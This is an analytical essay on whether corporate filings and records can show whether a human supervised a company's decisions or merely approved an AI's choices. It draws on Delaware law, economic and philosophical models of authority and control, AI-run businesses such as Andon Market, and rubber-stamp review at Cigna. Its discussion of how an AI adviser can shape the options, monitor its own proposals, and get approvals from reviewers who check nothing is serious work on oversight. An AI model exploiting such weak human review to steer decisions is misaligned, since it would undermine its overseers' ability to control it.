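# Whether corporate filings can distinguish human-supervised from AI-directed decisions

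## What corporate filings record about who made a decision

A corporate filing is a document that a company must submit to a public authority, such as a company registry, a regulator or a tax office. Filings let outsiders find out whether a company exists, where to sue it, who sits on its board, what it earns and what tax it owes. The people who designed the forms assumed that people run companies, so the forms have spaces for names and signatures but almost none for explaining how anyone reached a decision.

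When only people could work out what a company should do, it mattered little that filings don't show how a signer reached a decision. Executives now take advice from AI systems, and a few small businesses leave most of their daily choices to an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks on its own over days or months. An executive who weighs each recommendation signs the same papers as one who approves everything unread. A decision is AI-directed if an AI system settles its content and no person supervises it, even if a person signs. Anyone who wants the law to identify companies that run on such decisions has to ask whether a filing could ever distinguish these two executives.

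### The main kinds of filing

Delaware is a useful example because nearly 2.3 million businesses have registered there, including more than two-thirds of the Fortune 500, according to *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* (Quinn, 2026). A corporation there begins with a certificate of incorporation. Under the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law*, the certificate must give the company's name, its registered office and agent (the address and person to whom legal papers go), its authorised shares, and the name and address of the incorporator, who signs it. The incorporator can be another company and doesn't have to make any business decisions for the new one. The certificate must name the first directors only if the incorporator's powers end when it is filed. It must also state the company's purpose, but "any lawful act or activity" is enough. Provisions about how the company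 will manage its affairs are optional.

Under the Delaware Code's *Corporation Franchise Tax* chapter, a corporation's annual report must give addresses, the nature of the business, the authorised shares, the names and addresses of all directors, and the name and address of the officer who signs. The Delaware Division of Corporations' *Annual Report and Tax Instructions* define the nature of the business as what the company does to bring in revenue. An officer or director who knowingly makes a false statement in the report commits perjury. The signature proves that the signer has authority to certify the report for the company, but the chapter does not address whether the signer exercised any judgment. Many small businesses don't file a report because Delaware does not require one from limited liability companies, which have a looser legal form than corporations, according to *Annual Report*,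 a guide by the filing agent IncNow.

Ownership registers show who owns or controls a company. Britain's register of people with significant control mostly lists people who hold more than a quarter of a company's shares or votes. Delaware's annual report can't serve as an ownership register because the Delaware Division of Corporations does not require companies to name their shareholders or all of their officers in it. A person listed in a register could probably replace the board, but may not know how the board picks suppliers.

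Tax returns consist almost entirely of amounts. The main federal return for American corporations, Form 1120, covers income, deductions and tax due, and includes a balance sheet in Schedule L. Delaware uses the "total assets" line of that balance sheet to calculate its franchise tax.

Companies that sell shares to the public disclose far more. They publish audited accounts, business risks, executive pay and major contracts, and the chief executive and finance chief must certify the periodic reports. These filings occasionally describe how a decision was made. When shareholders have to vote on a merger, the document the company sends them usually explains how the deal came about, including who met whom, which advisers the board heard and which offers it turned down. But the company writes that history itself, after the event, and only for a few very large transactions, so a decision about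 a warehouse would have no such account.

### What stays inside the company

Most of the evidence about how a company makes decisions is in internal records that it does not file, such as minutes, emails, system logs, and the times at which people clicked "approve". The law requires some of these records. The Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law* requires one officer to record the proceedings of shareholders' and directors' meetings in a book. It also lets a board act without a meeting if every director consents in writing or electronically. The consents must then be "filed with the minutes", which means they go into the company's own minute book and not to a public authority.

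Such records can contain very little. A Delaware board may have a single member, who must be a human being, and that director can make a decision by electronic consent alone. The director can give the consent up to 60 days before it takes effect.

Prosecutors can subpoena evidence beyond the filings, and the parties to a lawsuit can demand each other's documents. The Delaware Code allows the Secretary of State to inquire into the truth of an annual franchise tax report, require the company's books and examine witnesses under oath. This evidence may well show who decided what, but someone must first have a reason to look for it, and the annual report seems unlikely to provide one. It contains no statement about how directors make decisions, so a director who approves every proposal without reading it can still complete the report truthfully.

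### Delegation and advice

Company law lets directors leave much of the work to others, so it doesn't start by presuming that a director who leaves work to an AI system is acting irregularly. Under the Delaware Code, a corporation's business is to be managed "by or under the direction of" its board, so directors can leave the managing to others under their direction. They can also delegate powers to committees. Section 141(e) fully protects a director who relies in good faith on the company's records, on reports from its officers, employees and committees, or on any other person whom the company selected with reasonable care and whom the director reasonably believes to be competent in the matter. Boards routinely rely on other people's analysis to value companies, settle lawsuits and buy land.

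Whether section 141(e) covers advice from an AI system is unsettled. Mojica argues in *AI In The C-Suite* that the section protects reliance on a "person" and that AI systems fit none of its categories neatly. He also notes that every case so far to invoke the section involved information that humans gathered and produced. It is also unclear whether the section protects a director who relies on a human expert passing on an AI system's conclusions. A director without this protection must defend the decision under the ordinary duty of care, but lacking the protection is not itself wrongdoing. Delaware's courts intervene only when directors have drastically departed from what one would expect of a careful fiduciary, according to the state's own guide to its corporate law.

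Lawyers who write on the subject mostly want directors to use AI but still think for themselves. Delaware's former chief justice, Strine (2025), writes in *Using Experience Smartly to Ensure a Better Future* that boards should test their preliminary decisions against AI without "blind deference". In Europe, Freshfields' *AI, Boardrooms and the Law* (2026) describes a German-language school of thought that would treat AI output much like a human expert's advice. Under this approach, the board selects the source with care, gives it a clear assignment, checks whether the answer is plausible and then forms its own view. The law firm also reports a growing argument that in some sectors a board could breach its duties by *not* using AI, if it decides on worse information as a result. So heavy use of AI advice is lawful and may become expected. These writers object to approval without judgement,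 and the ordinary forms have no box to record whether that happened.

### Two firms and a warehouse

Firm H and Firm R are invented Delaware corporations, each with one director who is also its chief executive. Both use the same AI system, which recommends a similar $4 million warehouse to each of them in the same week.

Firm H's chief executive reads the analysis, compares the price with recent sales nearby, asks whether the company needs the space, and approves the purchase. This executive has rejected several of the system's proposals in the past year. Firm R's chief executive opens the message and approves it without reading it, as with every previous message. Both then sign identical one-paragraph resolutions authorising the purchase.

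The firms' annual reports, deeds and tax returns don't distinguish H from R. The annual reports filed next spring will each include a director's name, a line of business and a signature. The deeds in the county land records list the buyer and seller. If the firms paid cash, the purchase doesn't even change the total assets on their tax returns (leaving aside fees and depreciation), because $4 million moves from the cash line to the lines for land and buildings.

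Firm H's refusals would distinguish the two firms, but filings don't record a warehouse that the firm decided not to buy. Internal records may show the difference if H's chief executive kept notes or the AI system logged how long each approval took. Both chief executives have the same formal authority, but only H's has what economists call real authority, which is effective control over what the company decides.

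### How much executives rely on AI

The available surveys measure attitudes, not how many chief executives resemble Firm R's. *The rise of AI board members* (Bana and Julka, 2026) reports that about 74 per cent of executives in a study by the software company SAP had more confidence in business advice from AI than in advice from colleagues or friends. The figure deserves some caution because SAP sells AI products to businesses, and an executive who trusts a source may still check it. Mojica cites a September 2025 survey in which 64 per cent of directors chose AI as a top business priority, ahead of mergers and partnerships at 58 per cent. That survey covers where companies mean to put their effort and doesn't establish who makes their decisions.

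A few organisations have given AI a role on their boards. Bana and Julka mention International Holding Company in Abu Dhabi, which appointed an AI system as a non-voting board observer in 2024, and Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund, Samruk-Kazyna, which gave one a vote in 2025. These cases are public because the organisations chose to announce them, which Firm R's chief executive has no reason to do.

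### Businesses openly run by AI agents

The best-documented business of this kind is Andon Market, a gift shop that opened in San Francisco in April 2026. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Andon Labs, a startup that studies how AI agents behave in real settings, took a three-year lease and gave an agent called Luna $100,000, a corporate card, internet access and an instruction to make a profit. Luna, which runs on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, designed the brand, chose the stock, set prices and opening hours, and hired the staff. By August the shop had made sales but no profit.

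Human attendants greet customers and restock the shelves, according to Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026). Andon Labs is their legal employer and guarantees their pay, so that no one's livelihood depends on the AI's judgement alone.

How much people *decide* is harder to establish. In June, *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reported that Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, described the company's shops and cafés as having no human decision-makers. That seems about right for routine matters. Thirteen days after the opening, someone on an internet forum asked for logs that would separate the human decisions from the AI's. Andon Market's *On Running a Real Business*, a blog post under Luna's name, replied with a description instead of logs. It said that no human had approved that week's orders for tinned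 seafood and greeting cards or the changes to staff schedules, and that broken tools and strategic uncertainties went to "the Board".

The shop's first dismissal went differently. An employee had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, and the agent had lost track of the attendance policy it had written. Staff at Andon Labs told it to search its memory for the rules and assess whether the worker was still a good fit. Stan writes that the agent recommended dismissal, and that humans reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. A court would probably treat those humans as the ones who decided, if the law firm Mintz (2026) is right that judges and juries will look to whoever acts on an AI system's recommendation. So within one shop, the greeting cards look like Firm R and the dismissal looks more like Firm H, except that people also prompted the recommendation they checked.

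The shop's publicity doesn't settle who makes its decisions either. Andon Market's website calls it "AI-owned" and attributes a motto to "Luna, Owner", but the two founders signed the lease, according to Good Morning America's *This San Francisco shop is run completely by an AI agent*. A business that profits from curiosity about AI has reason to overstate the AI's role, while other businesses might have reason to hide it.

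Skyfall AI, a San Francisco research company, announced a more formal arrangement in November 2026. Its system, Steve, which the company markets as an "AI CEO", runs three small online businesses it has bought. A human owner sets the direction and makes the business-critical decisions. Software checks every other action the system proposes against rules that come partly from the owner and partly from experience, taking into account the type of decision, the spending and the effect on customers. The action then runs automatically, runs with a notice to the owner, waits for approval, or stops. For example, an owner might let the system issue refunds of up to $30 by itself but hold back larger ones.

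Skyfall stores the matching rule with each decision, which is far more than any registry collects. The company also plans public dashboards of the decisions, but under anonymous names, so a reader could not connect a dashboard with a company's filings. A record that the owner approved a $50 refund would not show whether the owner looked at it. Skyfall is also inconsistent about how much the owner does. In the same announcement, it offers $2 million to acquire five more startups and run them "completely autonomously".

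### Why the question matters

Corporate filings would reveal that a company run by an AI system exists and give some information about its earnings. Some people who worry about AI systems acquiring money and influence also expect registries and tax offices to notice from these filings that no human runs the company. They reason that an AI system that wanted to gather money on any scale would need bank accounts, contracts and property, and so in practice a company, which would have to file. That part of the argument seems broadly sound to me, but expecting officials to notice that no human runs the company assumes that filings can show who decides.

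Delaware may eventually have filings designed to distinguish human-supervised from AI-directed decisions, since a draft bill there would let AI agents manage a new type of company. For existing companies, the nearest proposal is Strine's. He worries that businesses will use AI through entities that need no human fiduciaries, such as some limited liability companies, and he wants the law to trace ownership up to the ultimate human investors and managers. That would help victims find someone to pay them, but it wouldn't reliably detect AI direction, because in Firm R the search would immediately find a human manager with a name, an address and a genuine signature.

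## Deciding, ratifying and supervising

A disclosure rule needs a stricter meaning of "decide" than the everyday one, because most people would say that both chief executives in the warehouse example decided to buy when they approved the purchase. In the strict sense, a person *decides* by settling what the company will do. A person *ratifies* by formally approving a choice that someone or something else has worked out. A person *supervises* by approving a proposal that they understand, have the power to refuse, and would refuse if it were bad.

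By these definitions, Firm R's chief executive only ratified the firm's purchase. Firm H's chief executive supervised the purchase there, even though the AI system found the building and assembled the case for it. Only R's purchase was AI-directed, because nobody supervised it. These two cases are easy to classify, but most real approvals fall between such extremes. Economists, political scientists and philosophers had studied parts of the problem of classifying them long before AI systems gave business advice.

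### The four steps of a decision

In *Separation of Ownership and Control* (1983), Fama and Jensen asked why so many organisations survive even though the people who run them bear little of the gain or loss from their decisions. Their explanation starts by splitting a decision into four steps.

| Step | What it involves | In the warehouse purchase |
|---|---|---|
| Initiation | Generating proposals | Noticing that storage is short and picking a building |
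| Ratification | Choosing which proposals go ahead | Approving the purchase |
| Implementation | Carrying out the approved proposals | Agreeing terms, paying and moving in |
| Monitoring | Measuring and rewarding performance | Checking a year later whether the building has paid off |

The same people usually initiate and implement decisions, and Fama and Jensen call these two steps decision management. They call the other two steps, ratification and monitoring, decision control. They hypothesise that when managers don't bear the financial results of their decisions, the organisation survives by giving control to somebody else, usually with a board of directors at the top. A small firm can leave management and control with the same one or two people, as long as they, or people close to them, also own it.

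An AI system can take over all of initiation and implementation while a human keeps ratification. It could spot the shortage, choose the building, negotiate by email and send the payment, with a human approving the decision in a single click. Because the system bears none of the gain or loss, Fama and Jensen's reasoning supports separate control at least as strongly as it does for a salaried manager.

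A company can also hand monitoring to an AI system, which is riskier than it looks. If the system that recommended the warehouse also writes next year's report on how the warehouse performed, the chief executive will judge the system's next proposal by the system's own account of the last one. The chief executive still ratifies proposals but has lost the main way of learning whether they should be ratified. Fama and Jensen expected the boards of large companies to include several top managers, partly so that the board could hear from each of them about the others. A chief executive who gets information only from one AI system has no such cross-check.

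Their "ratification" also requires more than a signature, because it means choosing among proposals. Firm R's chief executive ratifies only in the formal sense, by signing.

Splitting a decision into steps doesn't always show who decided. Suppose a chief executive tells the system to find a warehouse within ten miles for less than $5 million, then signs whatever comes back. The human decided to buy a warehouse and set the limits, and the system chose the building. If the system instead offers a shortlist of three and the human studies them and picks one, the system has still ruled out all the others on the market. It makes more sense to ask who settled a particular question (whether to buy, where, at what price) than who decided on "the purchase".

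### Formal and real authority

A person can hold the right to choose and still have little effect on the choice. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) presents an economic model of this gap. A principal, such as a board or a chief executive, has formal authority, the recognised right to decide. An agent, such as a division manager, recommends a project. The projects initially look alike to both, and at least one is bad enough that choosing blindly would be foolish. Each then investigates, which takes time and effort, and learns either everything about the projects or nothing.

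A principal who has learned the facts picks her own favourite. If she has learned nothing and the agent has a recommendation, she approves it, because on average it is worth having and anything she picked herself might be worse. If neither of them knows anything, the organisation does nothing. Write *E* for the chance that the principal is informed, *e* for the chance that the agent is, and *B* for the value to the principal of her favourite project. The last ingredient is congruence, *α*, the fraction of *B* that she can expect when the agent's favourite goes ahead instead of her own. Her expected payoff is then

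*E·B* + (1 − *E*)·*e·α·B* − the cost of her own investigation.

An AI system could take the agent's place. If the human is informed 10 per cent of the time and the system 95 per cent of the time, then across 1,000 choices the human's own choice prevails in 100. In 855 of the other 900, the system is informed and the human approves its recommendation. In the remaining 45, neither is informed and nothing happens. The human signs all 955 decisions that the company adopts and so has all of the formal authority, but the AI system has most of the real authority because 855 of those decisions follow its recommendation.

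The human principal in this example approves the system's recommendations when uninformed because doing so earns more, not because she is lazy. If *B* is $1 million and *α* is 0.8, this policy brings in an average of $784,000 per choice, before the cost of investigating. If she refused everything she had not investigated successfully, she would average $100,000.

The model also implies that a better adviser gets less scrutiny. One extra percentage point of *E* is worth one per cent of (1 − *αe*)·*B*, or $2,400 with these numbers. It would be worth $6,000 if the system were informed only half the time, or $975 if congruence instead rose to 0.95. Aghion and Tirole conclude that, with human subordinates, the principal supervises more when the stakes are higher, and less when the agent works harder or shares more of her aims. So as AI advice improves, a company could drift from H's practice towards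 R's through steps that each look sensible at the time. Overload and urgency make this drift more likely. Aghion and Tirole remark that directors who get involved only once the annual report arrives usually have to rubber-stamp it.

Part of the model applies poorly to AI. Aghion and Tirole's principal loses by interfering, because an agent who expects her to overrule him puts less effort into finding projects. An AI system presumably produces much the same analysis whether or not anyone reads it, so a company that checks its AI closely should lose less initiative than one that checks its managers closely. The model also makes the crude assumption that people learn everything or nothing. H's chief executive, for example, knew the local prices and the firm's need for space, but probably knew little about the roof.

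A variation on the model, which Aghion and Tirole put in a footnote, helps with this middle ground. One of the serious projects would lose money, and the principal doesn't know which. She can withhold approval until the agent rules out the losing project with evidence she can check. Likewise, a chief executive who knows nothing about warehouses could insist on proof of clean title and uncontaminated land. The executive couldn't tell whether the building was the best available, but could reject certain bad proposals. This seems to count as supervision, though only over the defects the executive is equipped to catch.

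### Who writes the proposal

Even a perfectly informed human can end up approving something close to what the proposer wanted. Romer and Rosenthal (1978), in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, studied referendums on local spending, such as Oregon's votes on school budgets. An official or committee, the "setter", proposes a single figure. If voters reject it, spending goes to a fallback level set in advance by law. Voters can choose only between these two amounts, so they approve any proposal that is at least as good for them as the fallback, even if they would prefer a different figure.

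In a corporate version of this example, one chief executive replaces the electorate. The executive would ideally spend $4 million on storage and dislikes overspending and underspending equally. The firm currently spends nothing, and the AI system recommends $7 million, perhaps because its developers tuned it to avoid ever running out of space. Accepting would put spending $3 million above the executive's ideal, while refusing would leave it $4 million below, so the rational choice is to accept. The executive would have accepted any recommendation up to $8 million.

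The worse the status quo, the stronger the proposer's position. If the firm already spent $2 million on storage, the human would accept at most $6 million, and if it already spent $3 million, at most $5 million. Most voters can be better off when the setter may levy some tax without asking them, a result Romer and Rosenthal call seemingly perverse. Similarly, a rule that let the system commit $2 million without approval would raise the fallback from zero to $2 million and lower the final spending from $7 million to $6 million. Requiring a signature for everything can therefore reduce the signer's influence over the result.

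Rosenthal himself wrote in *The Setter Model* (2012) that the model imposes an enormously restrictive structure on politics. It is also restrictive when applied to a company, because a chief executive, unlike a voter, can ask for another proposal. An executive who replies "show me what $4 million would buy" ends the system's monopoly over the options. But asking takes some knowledge and time, and an executive who lacks both is in the same position as the voter.

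More rounds of proposals don't necessarily help a group. *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2023) models an agenda setter who makes a series of proposals, adapting each to the results of earlier votes. In rich policy spaces, the setter gets her favourite outcome in every equilibrium, whatever the starting point, even though the voters look ahead and she can't commit to future proposals. This should worry a board of several directors more than a sole chief executive, who would never vote to leave her own ideal once she had reached it.

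The chief executive who accepts 7 is an awkward case for the definition of supervision. The executive understands the proposal, can refuse it, and would refuse 9. So the approval counts as supervised and the decision isn't AI-directed, even though the system was tuned to produce exactly that figure. This seems right, but it shows that calling a decision supervised is a modest claim. A supervisor keeps out proposals that are worse than doing nothing, but would also need control over which options are offered to get the best one available.

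### Readiness to refuse

H's chief executive has rejected several proposals in the past year. The chief executive of another firm might read proposals just as carefully but never have rejected one, because all of them so far have been good. Whether the second executive is in control depends on whether control requires ever using the power to reject proposals. Philosophers have debated a similar question about moral responsibility.

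Until about fifty years ago, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility and the Principle of Alternative Possibilities*, both sides of the debate about free will and determinism usually assumed that people are responsible for what they did only if they could have done otherwise. Frankfurt (1969), in *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility*, argued against this assumption with a series of invented cases. In the best known, Black wants Jones to perform a certain action. Black can tell what Jones is about to choose, and will make him perform the action if he is about to choose differently. Jones chooses the action for his own reasons, so Black does nothing. Jones couldn't have done otherwise, yet Frankfurt thinks he is as responsible as he would have been without Black, because Black played no part in what led him to act.

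In an earlier case of Frankfurt's, Jones has already decided to do something when someone threatens him with a terrible penalty unless he does it. Jones is a reasonable man and would have given in to the threat if he had not already decided. Frankfurt concedes that it would be very hard for anyone to know whether Jones was moved by the threat, his earlier decision or both. The same difficulty arises when a chief executive approves a sound proposal after glancing at it. The analysis may have persuaded the executive, or the executive may have already intended to approve the proposal.

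John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza developed Frankfurt's idea into a theory of control. In *Precis of My Way*, Fischer (2010) explains it with a car whose steering has a hidden fault. The driver steers right and the car responds normally, but it would have gone right whatever he did. He has what Fischer calls guidance control, because he steers the car through the turn, but he lacks "regulative control", the power to make it go elsewhere. Fischer argues that responsibility requires only guidance control. People have it when they act through a process of thought that responds to reasons and is their own, rather than one implanted by secret brainwashing. The test of responsiveness is to hold the process fixed, vary the circumstances, and see whether the person would act differently when given good reason to.

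An approval screen can have the same fault as the car. Suppose the "reject" button on H's system doesn't work, so the purchase would go through whichever button the chief executive pressed. Unaware of this, the chief executive reads the analysis and approves the purchase for good reasons. If Frankfurt and Fischer are right, the chief executive is responsible for the approval. But nobody supervised the purchase, because the purchase of a bad warehouse would have gone through too. Guidance control may be enough for a court deciding whom to blame, but a regulator who wants to know whether a bad proposal could have been stopped also needs to know whether the button works.

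Under Fischer's test, someone who has never refused a proposal can still be in control, provided they would refuse a bad one. The test holds a person's habits fixed and changes the proposal. The careful colleague, who habitually reads, compares and asks questions, would refuse a warehouse at twice the market price. Firm R's chief executive, who habitually approves without opening the message, would still approve it.

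Deciding what to hold fixed is harder. R's chief executive would surely cancel the purchase if a colleague interrupted with news that the seller was a fraud. One could call that responsiveness to reasons, or say that the interruption replaced the usual process with another. Fischer relies on intuitions about clear cases of the same and different processes, but those intuitions help little here. For a disclosure rule, it seems reasonable to hold fixed what the person ordinarily does with a proposal and who usually warns them about bad ones.

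People also respond to some reasons and miss others. A chief executive who looks only at the price would reject an overpriced warehouse but buy a contaminated one. No one would catch every bad proposal, because even experts can't see some defects. So "would refuse a bad one" has to mean refusing a reasonable range of bad proposals, and the law would have to choose that range.

### Tracking and tracing

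Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, adapted guidance control to machines, starting with weapons that select their own targets. They argue that a person's presence in the process is not enough, since the person's task may be to press a button whenever a light comes on. They propose two necessary conditions for meaningful human control. The *tracking* condition requires the system to respond to the relevant facts and to the relevant moral reasons of the humans who design and deploy it. The *tracing* condition requires the system's results to be traceable to at least one human in the chain of design and operation.

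They borrow the idea of tracking from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, in which a person knows something only if the belief would have changed had the facts been different. Applied to approvals, this gives two conditionals:

- If the proposal were good, the person would approve it.
- If the proposal were bad, the person would refuse it.

Firm R's chief executive satisfies the conditional about good proposals but fails the one about bad proposals. A run of good results can't show whether an executive satisfies both or only the first. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe an image classifier that distinguished wolves from huskies without a mistake until someone noticed that it was responding to the snow in the background of the wolf photographs. A reviewer who approves proposals because they are well formatted could have an equally good record, as long as the good proposals were also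 the well-formatted ones.

Tracing explains how R's chief executive can still be responsible for a bad warehouse. A drunk driver may be unable to control the car at the moment of the crash and still be responsible, because the responsibility traces back to the choice to drink. The chief executive's responsibility can likewise trace back to the earlier choice to stop reading. That doesn't mean the chief executive supervised the purchase, any more than the driver controlled the car at the moment of the crash.

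A system can also be under meaningful human control without being supervised. The reasons it tracks can be those of people other than its operators, such as designers or legislators. A well-designed system at Firm R might respond to the aims of R's owners and the limits set by its designers, and so pass the tracking test without anyone reading its proposals. A firm whose decisions were all AI-directed might therefore satisfy a law that required "meaningful human control". Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, report that the phrase still has no universally accepted definition and that its supporters disagree about how to put it into practice.

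### Gates and switches

Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, sort human involvement by what it causes. A person's involvement is *constitutive* if the process can't produce a decision without that person. It is *corrective* if the process runs by default and the person can step in to stop or change it. The two are easy to confuse because they can look similar in practice. For example, human involvement is constitutive if software acts only when a human approves, but corrective if the software gives a human a short time to object before it acts.

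Firm R buys no warehouse until its chief executive clicks "approve", so the chief executive is causally necessary to every purchase, and the signature on the resolution truthfully shows this. But Baum and Laux define an overseer as someone prepared and able to monitor the process and to intervene so as to reduce the risks substantially. They deny that clicking "approve" on everything without judgement counts as oversight. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, complain that the phrase "human in the loop" blurs this difference between approving and overseeing, and lets companies present a system as safe by mentioning that a person is involved.

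Switches are hard to fit under the definition of supervision because it requires approval. Skyfall AI's system takes some actions with only a notice to the owner. Suppose an owner reads each notice in time to stop the action and lets the good ones run. Baum and Laux say that such watchful inaction makes no causal difference to the particular result, but does change what would have happened to a defective one. That is what matters in supervision, so it seems best to count the owner's deliberate silence as approval, but not the silence of an owner who was asleep.

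Supervision also depends on when the person steps in. Someone who reviews the logs every Friday is too late to supervise the decisions in them, though the review can improve later ones. Someone who sets limits beforehand, as with Skyfall's $30 refunds, has decided on the limit and left each refund to the system. Those refunds are AI-directed in the strict sense, though few people would object. It is a separate question how many such decisions, and how important, would make the whole firm AI-controlled.

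Baum and Laux distinguish two ways of using a system. A person may use it as one source among several and could have reached the same judgement without it. Or the system may become part of how the person thinks, as it does for a surgeon who sees tissue boundaries only on an augmented-reality display. They call the second arrangement hybrid and warn that it weakens the independence that oversight needs. H's chief executive compared the warehouse's price with recent sales nearby. If those sales came from a public register, the comparison was an independent check. If the same AI system supplied them, an error in its information about the local market would have affected both the proposal and the check, and the chief executive could have missed it even after reading every word carefully. Supervision therefore depends on the source of the person's information as well as on their effort.

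### The case for deferring

The example so far understates the case for Firm R's chief executive. People follow the advice of doctors and auditors without understanding most of the reasoning, and nobody thinks they have given up control of their health or money. If an AI system chooses warehouses better than the chief executive does, following it may be the most responsible thing to do.

Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, sets out the argument for the strongest form of this view, that a reliable system's verdict should entirely replace the user's own reasons. If an adviser reliably outperforms you, adding your own judgement risks making the result worse. For example, if a system is right 95 times in 100 and a person is right 80 times, a company that lets the person overrule the system whenever they disagree will be right only 80 times in 100. Wilson and colleagues cite some evidence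 of this risk, a review by Vaccaro and colleagues of more than a hundred studies. It found that humans and AI together did significantly worse on average than the better of the two alone. Combining them reduced accuracy where the AI was better than the humans and increased it where the AI wasn't. As systems improve, more human review could therefore lead to worse decisions.

Lange nevertheless rejects complete deference. A system with an excellent record may seem infallible, so users assume that it has already considered whatever they know. But H's chief executive might know that the firm's largest customer is about to leave, which would make the new warehouse pointless, and the system might not have access to that fact. Many systems also give verdicts without usable reasons, so a person who drops their own reasoning has none to replace it. Lange proposes that users defer unless the question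 lies outside the domain in which people have validated the system, there is evidence of bias or recurring errors, a comparably reliable authority disagrees, or the user has relevant information that the system probably didn't consider.

This is a sensible policy, and someone who follows it may accept nearly every proposal, but Firm R's chief executive doesn't follow it. A person who never opens the message can't notice that it concerns a type of property the system has never valued, or that it doesn't account for the departing customer. To apply Lange's grounds for holding back, a person must at least look quickly at each proposal and be ready to stop when one of those grounds applies. A chief executive who spent a minute doing this would be supervising in a limited way.

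Suppose instead that R's chief executive had spent a month comparing the system's past recommendations with the results, concluded that the system chose better, and resolved never to read another recommendation. That would be a real decision, and possibly a good one, but it would be a decision to let the system choose the warehouses. The purchase would still be AI-directed, because the system would determine which warehouse to buy and no one would be in a position to stop a bad choice. The label describes how the company reached the decision and implies no criticism of it. Some AI-directed decisions will be better than the supervised ones they replace, and a disclosure law could require companies to report them without discouraging them.

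### What the person would have done

Understanding and the power to refuse are, at least in principle, facts about the actual situation. An investigator could question the chief executive about the warehouse and test whether the "reject" button works. The remaining condition is that the person would have refused a bad proposal, and there may never have been one. Even that person may be wrong about what they would have done. Watching a reliable system for months without having to act is tiring, and a chief executive who sincerely expects to catch the next bad warehouse proposal may already have stopped paying attention.

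Whether a person supervised a decision they approved depends partly on how they would have answered a worse proposal. A record of approvals does not show this directly, because it lists only the proposals that arrived and the answers the person gave. Other evidence can support an inference about it, such as past refusals or the person's response to a planted error, a deliberately wrong recommendation inserted to see whether the reviewer catches it. Courts weigh comparable evidence when they decide whether a nominal director really made the decisions.

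## The argument that supervised and unsupervised approvals leave identical records

A signed approval looks the same whether or not the signer would have refused a bad proposal. This supports a general argument that no filing, however well designed, could distinguish Firm H from Firm R:

1. A filing contains outcomes and signatures.
2. Firm H and Firm R produce the same outcomes and the same signatures.
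3. If a filing also demanded an account of how the firm reached its decision, R could write one as easily as H, because R's AI system can draft minutes and reasons.
4. So no filing separates the two firms.

The premise about what filings contain is nearly true today, with exceptions such as the merger histories that public companies send to shareholders. But a legislature could change the forms, so the argument rests mainly on the third premise, which covers forms that nobody has designed yet.

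The premise that outcomes are identical is true in the warehouse example because the example stipulates it. It is less likely to hold over several years, since H refuses proposals that R would accept, and the two firms will gradually come to own different things. These differences don't help an outsider much, because companies own different things for many reasons.

The third premise is about what R could write, but a document's value as evidence depends on what firms like R actually write. The premise looks strong at first because H's chief executive might need an hour to write up the comparison with nearby sales and the reasons for wanting more space, while R's system could produce a similar page in seconds, including questions that R's chief executive never asked.

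### How much a document can prove

A document is evidence that a firm is AI-directed only if such a document is likelier to come from an AI-directed firm than from a supervised one. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose every firm is entirely one or the other. Write *A* for AI-directed, *S* for supervised and *D* for the document. Bayes' rule then gives

odds of *A* after seeing *D* = odds of *A* before × P(*D* | *A*) / P(*D* | *S*).

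The fraction at the end is the likelihood ratio. If it equals one, the document changes nothing, however official it looks.

In an invented population of 1,000 firms, 200 are AI-directed and 800 are human-supervised. Signed minutes are kept by 98 per cent of each group. The median approval takes less than ten seconds in 70 per cent of the AI-directed firms and 10 per cent of the supervised ones. In this example, approval times help distinguish the two groups, but the presence of signed minutes does not.

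| What an investigator finds | AI-directed firms (of 200) | Supervised firms (of 800) | Chance that the firm is AI-directed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed minutes | 196 | 784 | 20% |
| Median approval under ten seconds | 140 | 80 | 64% |
| Median approval of ten seconds or more | 60 | 720 | 8% |

The minutes do not change the probability that a firm is AI-directed. Fast approvals have a likelihood ratio of seven, which turns odds of 1 to 4 into odds of 7 to 4. Even so, 80 of the 220 firms with fast approvals are supervised, perhaps because most of their decisions are trivial. If only 2 per cent of all firms were AI-directed, fast approvals would raise the probability to just 12.5 per cent, and a regulator who acted on them would be wrong about seven firms in eight.

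The same method can test a form that asks about process. Suppose an annual report asked whether a person had evaluated each major decision before approving it, and that 95 per cent of supervised firms and 80 per cent of AI-directed firms answered yes. A yes would lower the probability of AI direction from 20 per cent to about 17 per cent. A no would raise it to 50 per cent, though only 80 firms in 1,000 would give that answer. So the question would have some value if a few firms answered against their own interest, perhaps because they feared the penalties for a false statement, but it would be almost useless for catching the AI-directed firms that answered yes.

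*The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) similarly argues that, in workplaces that use AI, a recorded human review may provide little evidence that the organisation could have detected or stopped a harmful course of events. It recommends measuring, among other things, how long reviewers spend on each case. Two scandals that predate current AI systems show what such measurements and sworn testimony can reveal that a signature does not.

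### Cigna's denial letters

In the autumn of 2021 Nick van Terheyden, a doctor in Maryland, had a blood test that confirmed a vitamin D deficiency. The health insurer Cigna refused to pay the $350 bill, saying the test was not "medically necessary". The denial letter carried the signature of a medical director, one of the doctors Cigna employs to review claims. ProPublica, working with The Capitol Forum, reported in March 2023 that this director had denied roughly 60,000 claims in a single month.

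Cigna used a system called PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis". Software compared the billing code for a treatment with a list of the diagnoses for which Cigna considered that treatment necessary. It paid the claims that matched and sent the others to a medical director for denial. Former Cigna doctors told ProPublica that they signed these denials in batches without opening the patients' files, and one said that signing 50 took about ten seconds. According to internal documents, doctors spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each of more than 300,000 denials over two months of 2022, or about 100 hours in total.

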